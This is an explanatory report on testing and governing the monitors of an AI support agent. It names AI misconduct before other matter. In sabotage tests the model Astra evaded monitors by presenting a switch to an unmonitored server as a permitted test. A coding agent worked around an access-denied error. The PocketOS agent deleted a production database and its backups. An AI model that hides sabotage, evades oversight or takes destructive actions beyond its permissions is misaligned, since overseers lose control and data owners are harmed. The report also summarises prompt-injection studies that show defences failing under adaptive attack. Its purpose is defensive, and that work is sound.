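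The monitors that performed best may also be hard to use in practice. In a test of sabotage against copies of OpenAI's own services, a monitor that had access to everything caught almost all of it, but OpenAI had set it up with little concern for false alarms. The monitoring system that OpenAI normally uses sometimes gave Astra's sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately. Astra once got past even a specialised monitor by presenting a switch to an unmonitored server, made in the middle of genuine work, as a permitted test.

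OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol has a related weakness, because it relies on a monitor's flags. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. Astra may misbehave less, or its misbehaviour may be harder to detect, and the comparison alone can't show which.

Concealment may also become easier with each generation of models. OpenAI writes that if the decline continued, it would probably soon be much less confident that its present systems could detect many forms of misbehaviour. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now". OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including methods that examine a model's internal activity.

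A company that rents Astra may see less of the model's reasoning than OpenAI does. The AI Security Institute relied partly on summaries of that reasoning, and in long simulated hacking sessions up to 80% of them were missing. If the same happened in the support agent's sessions, the company's monitor could often examine only the agent's actions, most of which would be ordinary look-ups and emails.

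## Testing the monitoring before and after deployment

A company can measure what its own monitor catches by staging leaks of invented data and then asking people to attack the system. The staged leaks, which are cheaper, come first because an attacker who finds an unmonitored channel will use it, and the company will learn nothing about the rest of the monitor.

### Four tests in order

The first test checks that the monitor receives everything on the data-flow map. For each of the support agent's six sources and five sinks, a tester performs one ordinary action, such as posting a note or fetching a web page, and looks for it in the monitor's records. The tester repeats this with sub-agents and with two tool calls made at once. Comparing the monitor's records with the mail server and network logs can reveal actions missing from the map. Typical faults at this stage are a tool an employee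 connected directly, a second account with the model provider, and a log that leaves out part of the session.

Next, the company places harmless markers in each source and tries to send them to each sink, which makes thirty combinations. A marker can be an invented customer in the database or an invented rule on a staff-only wiki page. The tester also sends the rule reworded and translated. The company should own all the receiving mailboxes and servers. A script should make the tool calls, because a model may decline to send the data, and the tester would then wrongly credit the monitor with blocking it. The monitor should block the forbidden flows and allow the permitted ones. This test reveals wrong labels, outdated lists of protected values, rules that don't check the CC field, and alerts that nobody receives.

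Testers need a way of counting leaks that can detect those the monitor misses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of defences for a chatbot that had three secrets in its instructions. An attacking program revised its prompts over up to 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model failed within 300 rounds. Another defence was a filter that searched replies for text from the instructions, and the program that counted leaks found none in 15,000 attacks on it. But that program also searched for exact text, so both would have missed a secret that the model had reworded or encoded. The researchers, most of whom work for a company that sells such testing, acknowledge this.

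The third test measures the monitor's errors on ordinary work. The company replays past tickets in a copy of its systems, once with the monitor and once without. It can then find thresholds that are too strict, patterns that flag parcel numbers as card numbers, and approval steps that delay routine replies.

Finally, the company commissions attacks on the monitor. The attackers should have its rules and prompts, and enough time to revise each failed attempt. One defence in the study by Deep and colleagues leaked only fragments in the first 25 rounds but nearly everything by round 277. These attacks reveal detectors that depend on familiar wording, judges that accept a false explanation, and permitted steps that combine into a leak.

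The attackers should also try each attack with the monitor switched off. If an attack fails then too, its failure against the monitor is not evidence that the monitor works. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist planted instructions, reports that an adaptive attack program failed, but does not count this as evidence of robustness because the program never received a signal it could use to improve.

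### Five measures

Suppose the company stages 100 leaks and replays 1,000 ordinary sessions. The table compares three invented results.

| Measure | No monitor | Monitor that blocks everything | Selective monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged leaks that reach a recipient | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Detection rate (staged leaks that cause an alert) | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| False alerts per 1,000 ordinary sessions | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
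| Median delay before detection | None detected | None | 2 seconds |
| Ordinary tasks completed, out of 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 880 |

The monitor that blocks everything is useless, but only the false alerts and lost tasks show this. It has a perfect score on the first measure and does best on detection and delay. The selective monitor detected 95 leaks but stopped 92, because three emails had already gone out when the alert came.

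Ten false alerts per 1,000 sessions would mean 100 a day for the support agent, though the test can't show how many real alerts there would be. The company also has to decide before the test which requests the agent should refuse. Otherwise it may count correct refusals as lost tasks, as the judge in Redpanda's tests did.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the company examines 300 ordinary sessions and finds no leak. If each session independently has a probability p of leaking, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

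(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. At 10,000 sessions a day, a 1% leak rate would mean 100 leaks a day. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't rule out 100. To bring the limit down to one leak a day, the company would need about 30,000 test sessions without a leak.

The calculation assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of those the agent will handle. Three hundred variations on one late parcel provide little evidence about refunds. An attacker violates the assumption by looking for the rare ticket that gets through and sending it repeatedly. A wording that no customer would use may work every time and still have almost no effect on the average.

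Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attack tool in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be about 99%. Some targets probably resisted nearly every attempt while others were easy to attack, and an attacker can concentrate on the easy ones.

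An attacker may need to practise on the real system. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks they optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. Needing the real system is less of an obstacle with the support agent, since anybody can send it tickets.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported what happens when the attacker knows the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The defences fall into four families:

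- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text. Liu tested versions of the first three.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a hidden test task.

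RPO and Circuit Breakers address users who try to get harmful answers from a model. The other ten defenses address planted instructions. One of these, Model Armor, could plausibly be used against both, but the researchers tested it on planted instructions.

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored the system's responses and revised the most promising texts. Depending on the defence, the researchers used a gradient method (which calculates which changes to the text should help most), a model trained by trial and error, or a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

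The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. The next table gives the results for agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack cases and the fixed attack both come from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
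| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard did best against the search, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. The search was also quick, typically needing 46 attempts when it succeeded against PIGuard, compared with 13 when there was no defence.

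A fixed attack can make a defence look good even when the defence does nothing. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. An adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases, both against the undefended model and with PromptGuard added.

People did better than the search on the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted. At least one contestant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the contestants because many people tried each combination and the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

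When the search attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that an outsider writing tickets wouldn't normally have. Nasr and colleagues defend this on the grounds that security designers usually assume attackers know the system. They left out defences that fix the plan in advance, such as CaMeL, because planted text could not have changed the plan in most of the chosen cases. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or detector to recognise hostile text, but they don't show how well rules on where data may go would work.

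### Replications, and defences that held

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave the attacker much less information. Their program receives only each attack's success rate and has six rounds to improve the attack. They tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, making the attacks adaptive raised their success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap. Averaged over the defences it tested on a small model, Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive one 41.8%.

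Defences that limit the agent's actions did better in AutoDojo. Progent checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a recipient, only if it can trace the value to the user. Neither allowed more than 11% of attacks in any category of AgentDojo task, and neither reduced task completion by more than seven percentage points. Ma and colleagues rated CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Several of these researchers also developed ROPE, so ROPE's result needs an independent test.

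They also found that vague requests are more dangerous. PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks when the user spelled out the task, but 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, planted text can pass as part of the task. A request like "Answer this ticket" is closer to the vague kind, so the company should test its monitor with the instructions the agent actually receives.

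Narisetty and colleagues separately tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and found that it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack to deceive the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules, which succeeded 2.6% of the time. Task completion fell from about 45% without Progent to 26% under this attack.

This is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers tried only one handwritten attack, and they suspect that disguising the request also made the agent less likely to carry it out. In one of the three groups of tasks, attacks never succeeded even without Progent. The researchers, whose company builds its own security tools on the same principle, describe the results as preliminary. A better test would include attacks that use only actions the rules permit, which they propose to try next.

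### What public test suites measure and omit

AgentDojo was published in 2024, and many later tests build on it. It gives an agent ordinary tasks and simulated tools, plants malicious instructions in the content the agent reads, and checks whether the agent did something forbidden, such as sending an email. A program does the checking, so the score doesn't depend on another model's output. AgentDojo reports how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its task, so a false alert counts only if it makes the agent fail, and an alert that comes too late to stop an attack counts the same as none. The attacks are fixed unless the tester replaces them, and AgentDojo doesn't cover leaks that happen without an attacker.

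Its successors fill some of these gaps. AgentDyn adds more open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo adds adaptive attacks to both suites. DTap, also from 2026, simulates more than fifty systems, including versions of Google Workspace and PayPal. It includes an attacking agent, but Ma and colleagues say it focuses on the program around the model rather than on added defences.

Chatbot tests can't replace these suites. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* describes an Intuit study of thirteen open models in which resistance to harmful requests in chat had a slight negative correlation with following the rules while using tools.

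Other test suites measure privacy leaks. PrivacyLens tests whether a model recognises that sharing something would be inappropriate, AgentDAM covers tasks on websites, and TOP-Bench measures what agents disclose through tool calls. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, observe that all three test single agents and do not check messages between agents. Their suite has 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each scenario lists the sensitive facts the agents have and which of them the task requires. AgentLeak then searches for leaks of the other sensitive facts using planted markers, a check for known data fields, and a language-model judge.

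It can record seven channels, though the main results cover three. In groups of agents, forbidden facts appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7%, and in messages between agents in 68.8%. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9% of runs. A single agent leaked in its final answer more often, in 43.2% of runs, so a company that checked only final answers would think the group was safer.

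In the study by El Yagoubi and colleagues, about 61% of the runs with a leak had none in the final answer. The paper says that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. It is the difference between the 68.9% of runs with any leak and the 27.2% with one in the final answer. Most of the missed leaks were overshared data that no outsider had received, but they still matter, as the leak through the support agent's shared notes showed. The study used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates for current ones may differ.

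### Penetration tests of agent products

In a penetration test, people with permission to attack a system look for ways in. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary products. The first product diagnosed and repaired software faults reported on GitHub. Anyone who could file a report could plant instructions in it and hide them from the employee who started the agent. The testers got the agent to run the testers' code on its host machine, where they could reach stored copies of other repositories. The product also posted detailed comments after failed attacks, which would help an attacker improve the next one.

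The second product let users build their own agents. It ran their code with too little isolation from the rest of the system, and a later user could find data left over from an earlier session.

The first product's developers had relied on the company's existing monitoring, which didn't flag the attacks because the activity came from trusted internal services. The logs also didn't always include the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results. A coverage test would have revealed these gaps in the logs before any attack.

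Eykholt and colleagues recommend running the agent's code in a sandbox that allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses, and basing access to each tool on the user, the data and the current task. They also advise companies to check what enters the agent, what it asks tools to do and what it sends, and to log its internal steps. Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, but strict development and review hadn't prevented them.

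### Testing a running system

The company should repeat the coverage and marker tests after every change, because a new tool, model or rule can open a gap in the monitoring. Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the code of the assistant OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw sets permissions at several levels, with complicated rules about which level takes precedence. A user can easily write a valid rule that does something other than intended. An audit of the settings may not reveal the mistake, whereas sending a marker tests what the rule does.

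Some gaps appear without the company's knowledge, for instance when a supplier updates a connector. If the company sends markers through the live system once a week, such a gap will stay open for three and a half days on average, or about 35,000 support sessions. With a daily test, the average falls to half a day, or about 5,000 sessions. The company should also repeat the adaptive attacks, though less often because of their cost. It can add attacks that succeeded in the past to its automatic tests, but blocking those doesn't show that the system can resist new ones.

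Markers test only the leaks that somebody thought to stage. To look for others, staff can read a random sample of sessions that raised no alert. This can find common faults but usually misses rare ones. If two of the day's 10,000 sessions contained an undetected leak, a sample of 300 would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

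## Responding to alerts and governing the monitor

When the monitor flags something the support agent has done or is about to do, the company's response can range from logging it to shutting the agent down. The company has to choose most responses in advance, because a tool call may finish in under a second and a person may not see the alert for hours.

### Six responses

| Response | Example for the support agent | Suitable for | Cost of a false alarm |
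|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Log that the agent opened a staff-only page | Permitted reads; actions the company can undo | Storage and review time |
| Mask | Hide a card number in a ticket before the agent reads it | Data the task doesn't need | A missing detail, such as a parcel number |
| Narrow the request | Return one customer's record when the agent asked for fifty | Queries broader than the task | An incomplete answer |
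| Hold for approval | Keep an email in the outbox until a person has read it | Actions nobody can undo | A customer who waits |
| Reduce permissions | Take away email and notes, but let the agent read the ticket | A session that shows signs of hijacking | A ticket that staff have to finish |
| Stop the agent | End the session and withdraw its credentials | Repeated violations, or a fault that may affect many sessions | All of the agent's work |

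The choice of response depends largely on whether the company can undo the action. If the agent writes a bad note, staff can delete it if no other agent has read it yet. If confidential data enters the agent's context but the agent hasn't sent any of it out, the company can restart the session without the data. These cases allow a mild response and a later review. An email to a stranger is irreversible, so the monitor has to check it before the agent sends it.

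A short delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. A monitor that takes two seconds to raise an alert can't stop an email that leaves at once. If a company holds every email in an outbox for thirty seconds, the alert comes in time, and few customers would notice the wait.

A deletion can be reversed only if a copy survives. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in spring 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses. An AI agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. Holding deletions for approval would have given someone the chance to refuse, and backups outside the agent's reach would have limited the damage.

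### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, run out of storage or take too long to respond. The company then has to either let the agent continue unchecked (failing open) or block whatever the monitor can't check (failing closed).

Emails, web requests and refunds should fail closed, meaning they are blocked when the monitor is unavailable. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the monitor by overloading it, for instance with thousands of long tickets. Failing closed does let that attacker halt the service, but an hour without the monitor would delay about 417 of the support agent's 10,000 daily replies, which does less harm than a leak of customer records.

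The agent can keep reading public help pages while the monitor is down. It can also keep choosing from a short list of standard replies if a trusted program fills in the details from the ticket author's record, since those replies don't depend on a check of free text. If records can't be written, the company should treat that as a monitor failure too, because nobody could later reconstruct what the agent sent.

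When the monitor comes back after an outage, it has to check the waiting emails before it releases them. An agent that gets no answer may try to send the same email several times, so each email needs an identifier that lets the program discard repeats. The company can test all this by switching the monitor off in a copy of its systems and confirming that the emails stop.

### What agents do after a refusal

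Blocking a tool call doesn't end the session, because the model receives the refusal and chooses another step. The OpenAI coding agent that received an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around it, and the PocketOS agent responded to a credentials problem with a deletion. These cases don't show how often agents try something else after a failure, but a company should expect it because the agent still has its task to complete.

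The refusal should therefore reveal little. "This message can't be sent" helps a hijacked agent less than a note identifying the sentence and the confidential page it matched. The refusal should also give the agent a legitimate way to finish, such as passing the ticket to a person. In its standard on agentic AI for public agencies, the Australian Government suggests evaluating the error messages that failed tool calls return and adding fallbacks where needed.

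The monitor can also count refusals and respond more strongly each time. Suppose it wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless calls, independently of one another. With 20 calls in a session, about 45 of 10,000 harmless sessions a day would have at least two refusals, but only one or two would have three or more. Stopping the agent at the third refusal would then interrupt very few harmless sessions. In practice the errors won't be independent, because an agent that rewrites a harmless email will often keep the phrase that caused the first refusal. Before setting the limit, the company should check how many of its own past harmless sessions would have reached it.

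### The reviewers' workload

If the company runs two independent detectors in sequence, the support agent triggers about 22 alerts a day, of which about two are real. At 15 minutes each, handling all of them takes 5.5 hours a day, or 38.5 hours over a seven-day week. That is one full-time job, with nobody to cover for illness and holidays.

Ten times as many alerts, or 220 a day, would take 55 hours a day to review. That is 385 hours a week, or nearly ten full-time jobs. Whether the extra review time is worth paying for depends on where the extra alerts come from. If the agent is handling ten times as many tickets, there are also about ten times as many real leaks to find. If the detectors are just more sensitive, the 220 alerts still contain at most two real leaks, and reviewers spend the additional 49.5 hours a day finding at most a fraction of one more leak.

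If alerts arrive evenly around the clock and reviewers work from nine to five, about 15 of the 22 arrive when nobody is there. An email held in the early evening would wait until the next morning. The company can pay for night cover or send the customer a standard reply promising an answer the next day.

Software can review some of the alerts. Microsoft (2026) claims that its Triage Agent can process about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue of Defender, its security product, and explain its verdict on each. If it could do the same for the support agent's 220 alerts, it would give verdicts on 176. Checking those at three minutes each would take a person 8.8 hours, and reviewing the other 44 alerts would take 11, which would reduce the total from 55 hours to about 20. But the 80% is the share of alerts that the Triage Agent can process, not the share it gets right, and a queue of suspected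 leaks through customer email may differ greatly from a typical Defender queue.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests for approval tend to stop reading them closely. About 92% of the support agent's alerts would be false, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would usually be right but would miss every leak.

People also dismiss many warnings in other kinds of software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the safety alerts in prescribing software. Many of those overrides were probably right, because many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that users continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. Differences between the two browsers'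 users may explain part of the gap, but the warnings also differed in design. A company therefore shouldn't assume that one approval screen will work as well as another.

Neither result gives a rate for people who supervise AI agents. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmations tire users, and Microsoft's list of ten agent risks includes the abuse of people's trust to obtain unsafe approvals, but neither source measures the danger.

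The company can measure how often its own reviewers miss leaks by adding one staged leak to the queue each day, which takes 15 minutes. If the reviewers caught all 30 in a month, their true miss rate for leaks of that kind would be at most about 10%, at 95% confidence. The approval screen should show the recipient, the exact text and its sources, all taken from the company's systems. It should not rely on a summary written by the agent, because a hijacked agent could use the summary to argue for its own request.

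### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft proposes to have AI agents do much of this supervision. It announced Guardian Agents on 19 October 2026 in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), a post by its head of identity and network access. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026), Guardian Agents explain why an agent's risk has changed, investigate the evidence, and recommend or apply containment. People keep control of objectives and consequential decisions.

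Three other new features supply the information and controls:

- Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority that an approved task requires, for as long as it requires it, under company policies that keep the agent from getting authority its user lacks.
- Dynamic Agent Risk combines signals from the agent's activity, its data, the network and other sources into an assessment that changes as the agent works.
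- Dynamic Conditional Access changes what the agent may do as the assessment changes. It can block writes but allow reads, narrow the data within reach, restrict connections, shorten or revoke access, or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, it can isolate or stop the agent.

Help Net Security describes an expense-processing agent that reads suspicious instructions and then attempts something unrelated. The system could take away the agent's permission to approve expenses but let it keep reviewing them. Because the agent has its own identity, the company can restrict it without locking out the employee it works for.

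Some of this had shipped by the end of Microsoft's Ignite conference in November. Project Perception, the security system that Guardian Agents extend, became generally available as Microsoft Perception. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* lists agents on general release that sort alerts, investigate attacks and write detection rules. Microsoft (2026) announced in a post of 17 November that Dynamic Agent Risk was moving to preview, a trial stage before general release. Business Standard also reports that some of the controls on agents, a group that includes the time-limited permissions, remained in limited preview. The article doesn't mention Guardian Agents by name, so a customer would need to ask Microsoft whether they were available.

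Microsoft also reports that since May 2026 organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its agent management product. That figure shows demand for an inventory but does not measure how well the controls work. Neither news report covers how often the controls stop a leak or restrict an agent by mistake.

### The cost of using AI to supervise AI

Steve Wilson, chief AI and product officer of the security company Exabeam, had doubts about this approach before Microsoft announced its product. He argued in a 2025 Computer Weekly interview (*Exabeam*) that having one AI check every prompt another receives might double a system's cost, since the check can take as much computing as the answer. It might also add several seconds to each prompt. He added that attackers can make instructions hard to recognise by writing them in other languages or emojis, or by embedding them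 in images and audio.

A company doesn't have to check every tool call with a large model. If each of the support agent's calls waited three seconds for a check, a session of 20 calls would take a minute longer. If only one of those calls sends an email, checking just that call would add three seconds and cut the number of checks by 95%. FlowSeal's selective checks raised the cost of a run by 18% and its duration by 39%, and Agent-Sentry rarely used its judge. Wilson's estimate describes the most expensive design, and a selective one can cost much less.

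Wilson called AI supervision "absolutely part of the answer", but he prefers to learn an agent's normal behaviour and look for changes. Exabeam sells both this kind of monitoring and agents that investigate alerts before a human analyst picks up the case.

Text that misleads the agent may also mislead a supervisor with the same weaknesses, which is a harder problem than cost. A Guardian Agent's powers also make it a target, because anyone who deceived it could get it to shut down healthy agents or leave a hijacked one running.

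### Fixed rules around a model judge

Microsoft's answer is to surround the model with controls that don't depend on its judgement. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes Abdo's argument that a model should not be "its own security authority". The same reasoning applies to a model that supervises another. For the support agent, a company could arrange the two parts like this:

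1. Ordinary code decides every case that has a definite answer. It refuses an email to an address that isn't on file, whatever any model thinks of the text.
2. A model judge receives only the cases that remain, such as whether a reply discloses a staff-only page.
3. The judge answers with one item from a fixed list: no objection, hold, reduce permissions or stop. It has no other tools.
4. Ordinary code applies the answer. If the judge gives no answer in time, or one that isn't on the list, the email stays on hold.
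5. The judge can tighten a restriction but can't lift one. Only a person can restore an agent's permissions.
6. If the judge tries to stop more than a set number of sessions in an hour, a person has to confirm the rest.

With this arrangement, an attacker who controls the judge can delay replies or get a bad reply past step 2, but can't send a customer's record to a new address. Harmful text can still get through if the fixed rules permit it and the judge misclassifies it. A company that finds this risk too high for its confidential pages has to keep those pages away from the agent.

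### What the monitor's records contain

A monitor creates a risk of its own because it collects the most sensitive content in one place. If each support session leaves 50 kilobytes of text, a month of 300,000 sessions takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. That log would include customers' complaints, database records, staff-only pages and any passwords that people pasted into tickets. A thief who copied it would get the records of every customer in the log, while the agent can see only one customer's record at a time.

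A company can reduce this risk by storing less. For most sessions, an investigator needs to know which record the agent read and where the reply went, so the log can contain the record's number, its label and a hash of the text instead of the text itself. The company could keep full content only for the 22 alerts and a random sample. With 300 sampled sessions, this would be about 3% of the day's total.

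Masking can remove sensitive data without destroying the evidence. If the monitor always replaces a given card number with the same code, an investigator can see that two emails contained the same number without learning what it is. Anyone with the key can reverse the codes, so the key needs separate protection.

Keeping content for seven days instead of thirty cuts the number of exposed sessions from 300,000 to 70,000, but a company may discover an incident after erasing the records of it. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, at least 44 days earlier, so even a thirty-day log would no longer have covered it. A reasonable compromise is to erase ordinary content early, keep identifiers and hashes for a year, and preserve everything connected with an open investigation.

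Reviewers should be able to open the session behind an alert but not search the whole archive. Bulk exports can require two people, and the system should record who reads the logs. If the monitor sends content to an outside company's model, that company becomes another sink on the data-flow map, with its own storage and staff.

The agent must not be able to change the log. The Australian Government gives the example of an agent with no permission to delete emails, audit logs or datasets, and advises agencies to monitor closely whether the agent stays within its permissions. Giving the agent no credentials for the log at all is safer still. Linking the log entries by hashes, as Aegis does, exposes later changes to them. It does not expose the removal of the most recent entries unless the company regularly copies the latest hash to another system.

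The company can erase content without breaking the hash chain if it encrypts each session's text with a separate key and puts only the hash of the encrypted text in the chain. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable, but the chain can still be verified.

### The people whose data the monitor reads

The monitor reads what customers write to the support agent and what employees write when they use or correct it. The rights of both groups depend on where they live.

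In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in monitoring records. The company needs a lawful basis for processing it, commonly its legitimate interest in security, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people whose data it holds. It must tell them about the processing, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and keep the data no longer than necessary. If the monitoring is likely to put people at high risk, the company has to assess its effects in advance. Customers can ask for a copy of their data, including data in the monitor's records, so the company must be able to find one person's entries. The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Briefly holding an email would rarely have such effects, but automatically closing a customer's account might.

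Employees have some privacy protection even on company systems. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The court asked whether he had been told beforehand, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A company that tells its staff it reads agent sessions to find leaks should not later use those sessions to rate their performance without a new legal assessment. In German workplaces that have a works council, the council has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' conduct.

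The United States has no general federal privacy law. California gives customers and employees rights over their data, and New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. In Australia, the Privacy Act covers most larger companies, and New South Wales generally requires 14 days' notice before workplace surveillance starts. A company with customers in several countries needs legal advice for each, but most of these rules are easier to meet if the monitor stores little content.

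### Who decides what

The Australian Government requires its agencies to monitor their AI agents continuously. It suggests allocating monitoring duties so that they don't overlap, and recommends a central "control tower" with a view of every agent. Leaving a duty unassigned can do more harm than assigning it twice. The table shows one way for the support agent's company to divide the duties.

| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
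|---|---|---|
| Which data may go where | The owner of the data, such as the head of support for customer records | The agent's developers can add restrictions but not remove any |
| Exceptions | The same owner, with the privacy officer for personal data | Each covers one flow and expires after 30 days |
| Changes to the monitor | Security engineers | A second engineer reviews each change |
| Stopping the agent | The security responder on duty | Stopping needs nobody's permission; restarting needs the data owner's |
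| Notifying authorities and customers | The privacy officer, with legal advice | The responder must inform the officer the same day |

Expiry dates keep exceptions from piling up. If the company grants two a week and none expire, it will have 104 after a year, and few people will remember why they were granted. With a 30-day limit, about nine would be in force at any time.

The responder needs authority to stop the agent before anyone has established the cause, because waiting for a meeting may let a leak continue, while an unnecessary stop delays some replies. Restarting is less urgent and can wait for the data's owner.

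Notification often has a legal deadline. Under the GDPR, a company that controls personal data must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Australian law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected serious breach, and then requires it to notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. Every US state has its own breach law, with its own definitions and deadlines.

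OpenAI reported the Medicare portal access to the Australian government on 10 September 2026, 84 days after it happened. It had learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days after the event, and took another 10 to 40 days to report it. Quicker decisions could have shortened only the second delay, because the first depended on detection.

These dates don't show whether OpenAI missed a legal deadline, because that depends on what data was involved and who held it. Breach laws mostly place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. If a company's agent enters somebody else's system, the system's owner may have to notify its own customers, which it can't do until it learns of the intrusion. The privacy officer should therefore contact the owner as soon as the company has good reason to believe its agent was responsible, even if the investigation is still under way.
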